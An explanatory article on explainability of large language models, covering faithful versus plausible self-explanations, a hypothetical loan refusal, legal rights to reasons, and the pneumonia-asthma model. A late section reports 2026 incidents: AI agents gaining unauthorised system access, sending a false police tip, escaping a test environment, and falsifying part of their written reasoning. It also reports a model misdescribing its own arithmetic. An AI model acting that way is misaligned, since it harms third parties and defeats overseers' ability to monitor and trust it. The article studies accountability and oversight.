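# Explainability of large language models: whether AI systems should give reasons people can follow, and the techniques that already do

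## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the conclusions of AI systems understandable to people. As early as the 1970s, researchers built medical advice programs from if-then rules, and a doctor who doubted the advice could ask to see the rules behind it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such list of rules. They learn from enormous quantities of text, and nobody writes down the steps they follow. Unlike the older programs, they can write a fluent reason for an answer on any subject when a user asks for one. That reason may have little to do with how the model produced the answer, and whether it does is a central question in explainability.

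An explanation is an account of why a system reached a conclusion, in terms its recipient can understand and use. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explainability for language models, also defines an explainable system relative to an audience, so the same system may be explainable to its engineers but not to its customers.

### Two ways to compute an answer

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a neural network, a huge collection of simple units that each take in some numbers, multiply and add them, apply a cut-off and pass on a new number. The network produces a score for every token that might come next. The software picks a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so an answer of two hundred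 tokens takes about two hundred rounds.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers. The weights are set in training, stay the same from one question to the next, and determine how the network computes. The activations are the values the network computes while processing a particular input. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts a model, which is closer to something grown, with ordinary software. Engineers write every line of ordinary software, and anyone who wants to know why a program did something can step through the code and find the line responsible.

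A symbolic system is a program that reasons by applying explicit rules to statements whose parts have stated meanings. It starts from facts ("the patient is receiving corticosteroids") and rules that join premises to a conclusion. An inference procedure finds rules whose premises hold and adds their conclusions to the facts, or works backwards from a question to the facts that would settle it. An expert system is a symbolic system that holds specialists' knowledge, usually as if-then rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule from MYCIN, an expert system for infections: if a patient has bacterial meningitis, is taking corticosteroids, and the evidence is only circumstantial, the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. A doctor can read that rule and disagree with it, which nobody can do with a single weight in a neural network.

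### One loan, refused three times

A hypothetical loan applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,350 of it towards existing debts. She has been in her job for 14 months and made two late payments in the past year. Her credit accounts are three years old on average.

The first lender uses a program with three rules:

1. If debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, the debt burden is high.
2. If the applicant has held the current job for less than two years, the income is unproven.
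3. If the debt burden is high and the income is unproven, refuse the loan.

Her payments come to 45 percent of her income, so rule 1 applies. Fourteen months is less than two years, so rule 2 applies. Together, the two conclusions satisfy rule 3, so the program rejects her application. That sequence is a trace, a record of the steps a system took to reach a conclusion. The lender can give her the trace as it stands, and can truthfully tell her that the late payments played no part.

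A dependency record is a stored list of the premises behind a particular conclusion. For this refusal, it holds her income, her debt payments and the date she started her job. Doyle, who built an early program of this kind, described such records as a way of tracking which information came from which. If her employer writes that she actually started 26 months ago, the program can look up what depended on the wrong date, withdraw "the income is unproven", and withdraw the refusal with it. The trace and the dependency record hardly differ when there are three rules, but with five hundred, the trace may also contain every dead end the program tried, which the dependency record leaves out.

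Neither of them tells her why the line falls at two years. Perhaps earlier borrowers in new jobs defaulted more often, or someone copied the figure from an old manual. She would be asking for a rule justification, which is the reason a rule is correct, not just confirmation that the program applied it. Clancey encountered this gap in a MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but none of that was in the program, so even a perfect trace of its reasoning could not justify the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled knowing what all the words in the rule meant and still not understanding why it was correct.

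The second lender uses a weighted sum. It multiplies each of five numbers by a fixed multiplier, adds the results, and lends if the total is zero or more. The last column compares her with a typical approved applicant, who scores 133. That applicant has debt payments at 30 percent of income, five years in the job, no late payments, accounts seven years old and $3,500 a month.

| Input | Her value | Multiplier | Points | Points relative to typical approved applicant |
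|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, % of income | 45 | −2 | −90 | −30 |
| Months in current job | 14 | +1 | +14 | −46 |
| Late payments in past year | 2 | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| Average age of accounts, years | 3 | +4 | +12 | −16 |
| Monthly income, hundreds of dollars | 30 | +3 | +90 | −15 |
| Total | | | −4 | −137 |

Again the lender can print the whole calculation, but it is harder to name a single reason for the refusal. Debt payments take the most points off her score. Compared with the typical approved applicant, though, she loses the most points for her 14 months in the job. One fewer late payment would have got her the loan, as would four more months in the job or $60 a month less in debt payments. All of these explanations are true, so a letter that gives only one is incomplete.

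Real lenders use similar formulas. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression (a weighted sum that a curve converts into a probability) and gave interpretability as a reason. But Lipton is wary of reading too much into the multipliers. In a model of flu risk, the multiplier for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, "+1 per month in the job" describes this formula with its five inputs, and may be a poor guide to how time in a job affects repayment.

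The third lender pastes her whole file into a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. The model writes that it refuses the loan because debt payments take too large a share of her income and she has been in her job for only 14 months. This is a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. (The text a model writes before its answer, while working on the problem, is its chain of thought; some authors count that as self-explanation too.)

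The model's sentence reads better than the trace or the table, but it is just further output, generated token by token like the refusal. The rule program, by contrast, could not have refused without going through the steps in its trace. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model asked for its reasons runs again with no access to information about the weights and activations behind its first answer, and so cannot be reporting on them. Later evidence shows that the title is too strong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped other models predict what a model would do, and for the best performers corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations are therefore informative, but they aren't guaranteed to be accurate, so the third lender can truthfully tell the applicant only that the model refused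 and that it wrote this sentence. To say "We refused you because of your debts", the lender would need separate evidence.

### Convincing reasons and real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the conclusion, and plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, and argued for testing them separately.

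A reason can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the third lender's model refuses the loan, citing the applicant's debts and her short time in the job, and her file also contains a rent history with a few gaps. Staff halve her debts, move her start date back five years and run the file again, but the model still refuses. They then restore those figures and fill the gaps in the rent history, and the model approves the loan in all twenty runs. The reasons it cited were true of her and are respectable grounds for refusing a loan, but neither decided the outcome. Omitting the rent history could hide something serious, because the US Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

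Researchers have observed a Claude model giving an explanation that did not match how it reached its answer. Batson's team examined the model's activations as it added two numbers. One path through the network worked out the last digit while others estimated the total. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. According to Batson, the model had learned a way to add during training and, separately, how people describe adding.

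An explanation can also be faithful but useless to the applicant. For example, an engineer might find that suppressing a certain pattern of 212 activations turns the refusal into an approval, and the lender might put this in its letter. US law accepts a milder version of this failure. Regulation B, which governs credit decisions, requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually used, even one like "age of automobile" whose bearing on creditworthiness the applicant may not see. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, notes that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so she is entitled to something from the trace but not to the rule justification.

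Readers cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's working would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, as the lender's staff did by altering the file. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this testing as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the computation loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. "Mainly your debts and your short time in the job" would be a fair summary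 of the weighted sum, but a false summary of what the language model did in the rent case.

### Explainable, interpretable, transparent

Authors define interpretability and explainability in conflicting ways. For Batson, interpretability means working out step by step how the system does what it does, and explainability means producing an account that makes sense to someone, even if it is not causally correct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses these definitions. There, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two terms as synonyms.

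"Transparent" also has more than one meaning. NIST uses it to describe how much information about a system reaches the people who deal with it. Lipton uses it to mean that people can understand how a model works and, in the strictest sense, that a person could take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A language model whose developer publishes all its weights does well by NIST's standard but falls far short of Lipton's. Lipton adds that no type of model meets this standard automatically, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

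The least confusing usage is to call a system explainable if the people who receive its conclusions can get explanations of them, interpretable if specialists can work out its mechanism, and transparent if outsiders can inspect it. The three-rule program is all of these if the lender publishes it.

### Who is asking

Herrera cites a scheme with six audiences: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. For the loan, four recipients matter most.

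The applicant wants to know whether the lender got her facts right and what she could change. Regulation B helps by prohibiting replies such as "you failed to reach the qualifying score". *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Colorado will also require banks to show refused applicants all the data their AI used and let them correct it. That would let her find the wrong start date, but she still wouldn't know which of the data affected the decision.

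The loan officer, an expert user, has to decide whether to overrule the system and may have information it lacks, such as that the new job is a promotion within the same firm. Expertise also changes what counts as plausible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary impresses a layperson while a doctor spots the bad reasoning. They suggest that experts treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, but also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. These positions are in tension, but the loan example shows how both can be right. The officer can judge an argument about debt on its merits, whatever its source, but the applicant may spend a year paying off debts because of it and so needs to know that debt was the actual reason for the decision.

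The engineer needs to know how the system works across thousands of files, so the 212 activations that meant nothing to the applicant may be what the engineer was looking for.

A court must decide whether the stated reason was the real one and whether it was lawful, so it needs faithfulness first and then the rule justification. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending. Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if its claims can be shown to be false and the decision can be changed when they are. "Fourteen months in the job" is such a claim. Disproving it would overturn the first lender's refusal, but the third lender's model would still refuse the applicant because of her rent history.

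## The argument from accountability

In *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming* (2015), the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber recounted from memory a conversation with Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT. Sussman told her that most AI research bored him because it produced black boxes, systems whose workings nobody can see. He wanted accountable software that could tell him why it acted, what it expected to happen and what happened instead. He said that if a self-driving car drove off the road, he could sue the developer, but "would much rather take the AI to court".

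That wish is odd if taken literally, since a car's software has no money to pay damages. Lemmer-Webber concluded that an AI system should be able to express its reasoning, and that people should check whether its assumptions were correct. On that reading, the AI is more like a witness than a defendant, and its predictions would be valuable evidence. If the software predicted that the road would continue straight, the car's map or cameras were at fault. If it predicted that the car would hit a pedestrian unless it swerved, the case looks quite different.

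Sussman's demand makes most sense as the conclusion of an argument with three premises:

1. People can fairly contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it.
2. The reasons they get must be the ones that produced the decision.
3. Only the system that made the decision can supply those reasons.

If all of these are true, nobody should let a system make decisions about people unless it can explain itself faithfully.

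### Paying for harm without asking why

Courts often award damages without hearing any reasons. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that the defendant caused the injury, but not that the defendant was careless. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues from law, computer science and cognitive science give American product liability as an example in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). Someone hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without finding out how the manufacturer chose the design. The rule puts the burden of testing on manufacturers, who have the resources for it. Insurance can go further. Since 1974, New Zealand has run a public scheme that pays people injured in accidents regardless of fault. Under such a scheme, the passengers in Sussman's car would be paid without anyone having to question the software.

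Courts have started to treat chatbots in a similar way. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that product liability could not apply because it offered a service (Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground. A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had objected that users could check the answers themselves, but according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. Sussman would rather have questioned the AI, but these courts considered the company's liability and did not need to know why the model had produced those words.

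This approach suits injuries much better than refusals. A crash is bad whatever caused it, but a lender may lawfully turn people down. A lender that had to compensate everyone it refused would stop lending. A refusal wrongs the applicant only if it rests on false data or on a forbidden ground such as race, so she needs to know the reason to tell whether she has a complaint.

Statistics fill part of the gap. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026) argue in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that regulators and companies should put more weight on monitoring outcomes. A lender's overall figures might well show that it favours men over equally qualified women. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, though, that nobody can assign blame for a particular decision from such figures. A regulator could use them, but the loan applicant could not learn from them whether the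 lender had treated her unfairly.

People can sometimes defeat an accusation or overturn a decision without learning the reasons behind it. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. Whether someone committed a fraud is a question of fact, so a good alibi can settle it regardless of how the software picked her out. A prediction that a loan applicant will default within three years is harder to contest, because when the lender refuses the loan there is no fact to check the prediction against. The applicant can challenge only the data and the reasoning.

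So the first premise holds only where the reason is what makes the decision wrong, or where nobody can yet check the conclusion by other means. It is probably strongest for public authorities, because a parent whose benefits stop has no other agency to apply to, while someone refused by a bank can try another. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI. The paper cites the Dutch tax authority, which for years used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims.

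Giving reasons also takes time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not, because their time is worth more and they make fewer mistakes. They find that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person making it, when somebody could act on an error if they knew about it, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. A loan refusal based on a file with a wrong start date meets all three conditions, which a music recommendation rarely does.

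### People are black boxes too

At the party, another guest asked Sussman how his system could avoid being a black box. According to Lemmer-Webber, he replied that a running program is a black box, and "so is your brain". But a person can still explain the reasoning behind an action, and that reasoning is all anyone can inspect.

He assumes that people report their reasoning accurately, but they often don't. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The language model misreported its reason in a similar way when it refused the loan because of rent history but cited the applicant's debts.

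The double-standard objection is that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued this in 2019, adding that critics possibly overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People accept a judge's reasons for a sentence without asking how her neurons produced it. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that people should ask AI for the same kind of explanation they accept from each other, which gives reasons without describing the mechanism.

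The law already excuses some human decision-makers from giving reasons. A US judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report one justification: jurors who had to explain themselves in public might choose popular verdicts over correct ones. They add that AI systems are not subject to this pressure and so don't need the same protection.

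The objection that people also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons succeeds against anyone who demands a full account of an AI system's inner workings before trusting it with a decision, but it does not excuse false reasons. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of race and records the reason as "debts" has broken the law, and it is no defence that people often deceive themselves. People accept unreliable human testimony because they have little else, and they check it through cross-examination, written records and appeals.

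There are also reasons to expect more of an AI system than of a person. A lender can repeatedly change one line in a loan file and have a language model decide again with no memory of its earlier decisions, which is impossible with a loan officer. A large lender may also use the same model for every application, so one bad reason can harm thousands of people. And people tend to misremember what they expected once they know the outcome, whereas a prediction that a car's software stored before a crash would stay the same.

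In other respects people are better at explaining their decisions. A doctor can usually say something about a diagnosis months later without having planned to, while an AI system can do so only if its engineers decided in advance to store the inputs and the intermediate steps. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a person to, so that nobody can escape the duty by handing the decision to a machine.

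Sussman wanted systems to give more reliable explanations than the shoppers did, and wanted them built on what he calls propagators, in which each result carries a record of where it came from. A language model's self-explanation has no such record, so his comparison with the brain is less reassuring than he intended. The second premise still holds, because a false reason can lead the loan applicant to fix the wrong thing.

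### Who can supply the reasons

The lender's staff in the rent case found out what had decided the application by altering the file, with no help from the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think most legal demands for explanation can be met in this way. In their view, a useful explanation of a decision answers at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors?
- Would changing a particular factor have changed the outcome?
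- Why did two similar cases end differently?

An AI system's decision can be explained without following the numbers through the network. One proposal is to treat the explanation as a separate product, which another company might even supply. The explanation is a simple rule, such as "refuse if the rent history has gaps", that takes the same input as the AI system. If the system's output for a file *x* is *f*(*x*) and the rule's output is *e*(*x*), the rule is locally faithful when *e*(*x′*) = *f*(*x′*) for files *x′* that differ slightly from *x*. A regulator can count how often the two agree, and could require them to agree in a certain share of cases.

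The third premise, as stated, is therefore false, at least for the question of which facts decided a case. But the method has weak points, and language models make some of them worse. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assumed that small changes in the input would not cause large, chaotic changes in the output. Language models can change their answer when someone merely rewords the question. They also choose tokens partly at random, which is why the lender's staff needed twenty runs. In addition, a file of free text has no box marked "race" for a tester to change, and an applicant's name, street and school may all be clues to it.

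Leaving race out of the file does not solve this. AI systems can reconstruct sensitive facts from things like shopping patterns, so a lender has to collect data on race to check that its system is not using race. The tester also has to suspect a particular factor before testing for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede that in litigation the relevant factor often emerges only later, when it may be too late to obtain the data. If the staff had never thought of the rent history, they could have spent a month altering the debts in her file and learned nothing. A reliable list of what the system had used would have shown them where to look, so this part of the third premise is worth keeping.

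Outsiders also lack access to the system, which the lender owns or rents from another company. The applicant cannot run her file through it twenty times, and if she asks to, the lender may reply that the system is a trade secret. Sussman told Lemmer-Webber that the systems he wanted required software freedom, the right of users to inspect and change the programs they depend on. Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask less of companies, since testing a system from outside shows how it treats a case without revealing its contents. Some companies refuse even this, as one did with a customer in Vienna.

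### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had used an automated credit assessment to conclude that she could not afford it. The woman, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

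The company pleaded trade secrets. It told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. Neither statement was consistent with refusing her a contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken EU data protection law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had told her enough. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert, who said that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. To check this information, she would also need a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice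 whether the law required the company to disclose this much.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words as a genuine right to an explanation. The court reasoned that people also have the right to contest such decisions and cannot do so properly unless they understand the reasons. This is the first premise of the accountability argument, limited to high-stakes decisions.

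The Court then set two requirements that are in tension. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", which in effect requires a faithful explanation, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the second requirement, so a trace can satisfy the Court only if it is short enough to follow. A company also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated.

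The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Her expert's list contained far more information but would have been much less useful to most people. The Court also required the company to explain any difference between the real assessment and the "equal weighting" it had described earlier.

The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer sees. CK may therefore never see the formula. The Court also held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

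The first of the three lenders could send the applicant its three-rule trace. The second should not rely on its table of multipliers, but could tell her that four more months in her job would have got her the loan. The third could not safely send her the model's written explanation, because the procedure "actually applied" had nothing to do with her debts. It could instead tell her that the model approves her once the gaps in her rent history are filled. That answer would probably be enough, and the lender could find it without looking inside the model.

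However, several other changes would also have got her the second lender's loan. The judgment does not specify which of them a company must report, so a lender could choose the least embarrassing one.

### Other duties to give reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The CFPB applied this duty to AI in a 2022 circular. A lender may not base a credit decision on an algorithm too opaque to yield specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own system is no defence. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form when the real reason was different. The circulars are only guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the CFPB withdrew them.

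US and EU law both require the real reasons, but Europeans can also ask how a factor counted, which US lenders don't have to explain. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Vienna case, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither body of law requires a full rule justification.

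The GDPR right covers only decisions that software makes alone, so if a loan officer approves each refusal, the lender may argue that a person decided. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

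It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, which now applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in that chapter, so it appears to be in force already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system legally has that status until the classification rules apply. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be wiser to rely on the GDPR if she can.

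### AI that nobody can scrutinise

All these laws assume a decision about a particular person, who is told of it by letter and can object. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. They argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to some of OpenAI's own systems and to those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

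The objection from strict liability applies here too. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke in, and a court could order OpenAI to pay for the damage without reading what the agents wrote, so O'Keefe and Winter would be wrong if accountability meant only compensation.

Other questions do depend on the agents' reasons, including whether a person gave them the idea, whether they misread a badly worded task or deliberately worked around a restriction, and whether the next model is likely to do the same. O'Keefe and Winter call the break-in a conspiracy, which in criminal law implies an agreement and a purpose. Records of network traffic would rarely establish either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators relied mainly on the agents' own written reasoning, a small part of which the agents had falsified. Such evidence may become scarcer, since OpenAI's Astra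 model uses a technique that lets it depart from the usual step-by-step reasoning (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026).

O'Keefe and Winter are therefore right about blame and prevention. But a system that people could scrutinise is of little use if nobody keeps the evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not say what evidence they must keep. Companies also have a motive to keep little. Michael Celone and colleagues argue, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), that a company which investigates the root cause of an incident creates evidence for the people suing it. As American courts apply product liability to AI, and a European directive now classes software as a product, companies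 have more to fear from their own investigations and so write down less. Product liability, which was supposed to make the reasons unnecessary, may therefore also make them harder to find.

Courts already have a partial remedy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a judge may draw inferences against a party that fails to produce information it could have kept, and that some courts impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. If a developer deleted its agents' logs, or chose a design that left nothing to log, a court might then accept the least favorable account of why the agents acted as they did. This would discourage opacity without banning any technique. It would work less well against a developer that kept all the records it could and still couldn't interpret them.

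## The argument from finding errors and deciding when to trust

Reasons can be useful before anything goes wrong, as well as in court afterwards. Someone who can read how a model reaches its conclusions may find faults that don't show up in its test scores. A user who sees the reasons for a particular answer may also be better at judging whether to rely on it. The best-known evidence that reasons help people find faults is a medical model that its developers decided not to use. The evidence that they help users decide when to rely on an answer comes from experiments on users and is much weaker.

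### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in the project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, the method FICO used for credit scores, scored 0.77.

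Another program learned if-then rules from the patients' records. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, and doctors often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

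The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about the patterns they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could find the multiplier for asthma and change it.

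Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that adds up a separate score for each fact about a patient, plus scores for a few pairs of facts:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, *β*₀ is a baseline, *xⱼ* is a fact such as the patient's age, and *fⱼ* is a curve learned from the data (in logistic regression, always a straight line). Because the model adds the scores, a doctor can look at the curve for temperature on its own and see that a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One extra point raises a patient's risk from 10 percent to 23 percent.

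Caruana and colleagues trained this model on 9,847 patients, using 46 facts about each, and tested it on 4,352 others. The entire model consists of 56 graphs. One of them showed asthma lowering the risk, as before. Others showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed, and Caruana later also mentioned heart disease. The likely cause was again early and aggressive treatment. The team could fix the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

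### Why the test scores looked fine

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records they didn't use to train it. But the held-out patients had been treated at the same hospitals as the patients in the training data, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care.

Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and that 20 in 100 would die at home. The held-out records show 5 deaths per 100 asthmatics, so a model that predicts a 5 percent risk looks perfect, and one that predicts 20 percent looks badly wrong. The records measure the risk of death under the usual treatment, but the hospital needs to know the risk for a patient it sends home. More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of the risk under the usual treatment more precise. Correcting the asthma graph would make the model safer but probably lower its test score.

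Caruana points out that an insurer could use the uncorrected model to predict how many patients would survive, because its predictions are right for that purpose. Researchers could measure the risk at home directly only by sending some seriously ill patients home at random, which would be unethical.

People can read a model and still miss its faults. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what everybody believed, but a misleading pattern that fits medical opinion might go unquestioned. Faults are also easier to miss in a large model. Caruana and colleagues built another model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked only at the six largest contributions to the risk for each of three patients. The remaining terms could easily contain an error like the asthma rule.

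### Nobody is sure why lithium works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already manages without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works, because trials show that it does. Explanations have also misled doctors. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes London's example of radical mastectomy, a drastic operation that surgeons long preferred because, in theory, removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concluded that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

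London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia study. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He would restrict each model to the decisions it has been tested for, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.

This diagnosis is fair, but the team caught the mistake in time only because someone read a rule. A clinical trial could also have revealed the problem, but only after doctors had sent asthmatics home and some had died. The project was planning a trial, and it used readability to decide which model was safe enough to try on patients. A trial is therefore a poor substitute for reading the model first, at least when the trial can kill people.

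In another reply to London, Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that a doctor who prescribes lithium can look up the age and sex of the people in the trials and how many of them improved. The doctor also knows which facts about her patient led her to choose the drug, and can reconsider if the patient is very different from the people in the trials. A doctor using an opaque model may know who was in the training data, but not which of the patient's characteristics affected the recommendation.

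Grote (2023) adds in *The Allure of Simplicity* that drug trial results carry over to new settings better than trial results for models, which can fail in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Grote also cites a 2021 study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models scored well, but many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

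Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare a patient with a model's training data, as they would with the subjects of a drug trial. In their view, a failure to generalise reflects poor data or a poor algorithm, which developers can reveal by disclosing how they built the model. They add that a sensible-sounding explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Comparing patients with the training data deals with the Thai hospital, since staff can see that a photograph is too dark without knowing anything about the model. It works less well for the X-rays, because a doctor could not have learned from any description of the training patients that the model was using the printed text. Tests at other hospitals might have shown that its accuracy fell, but the developers would still have had to find out why.

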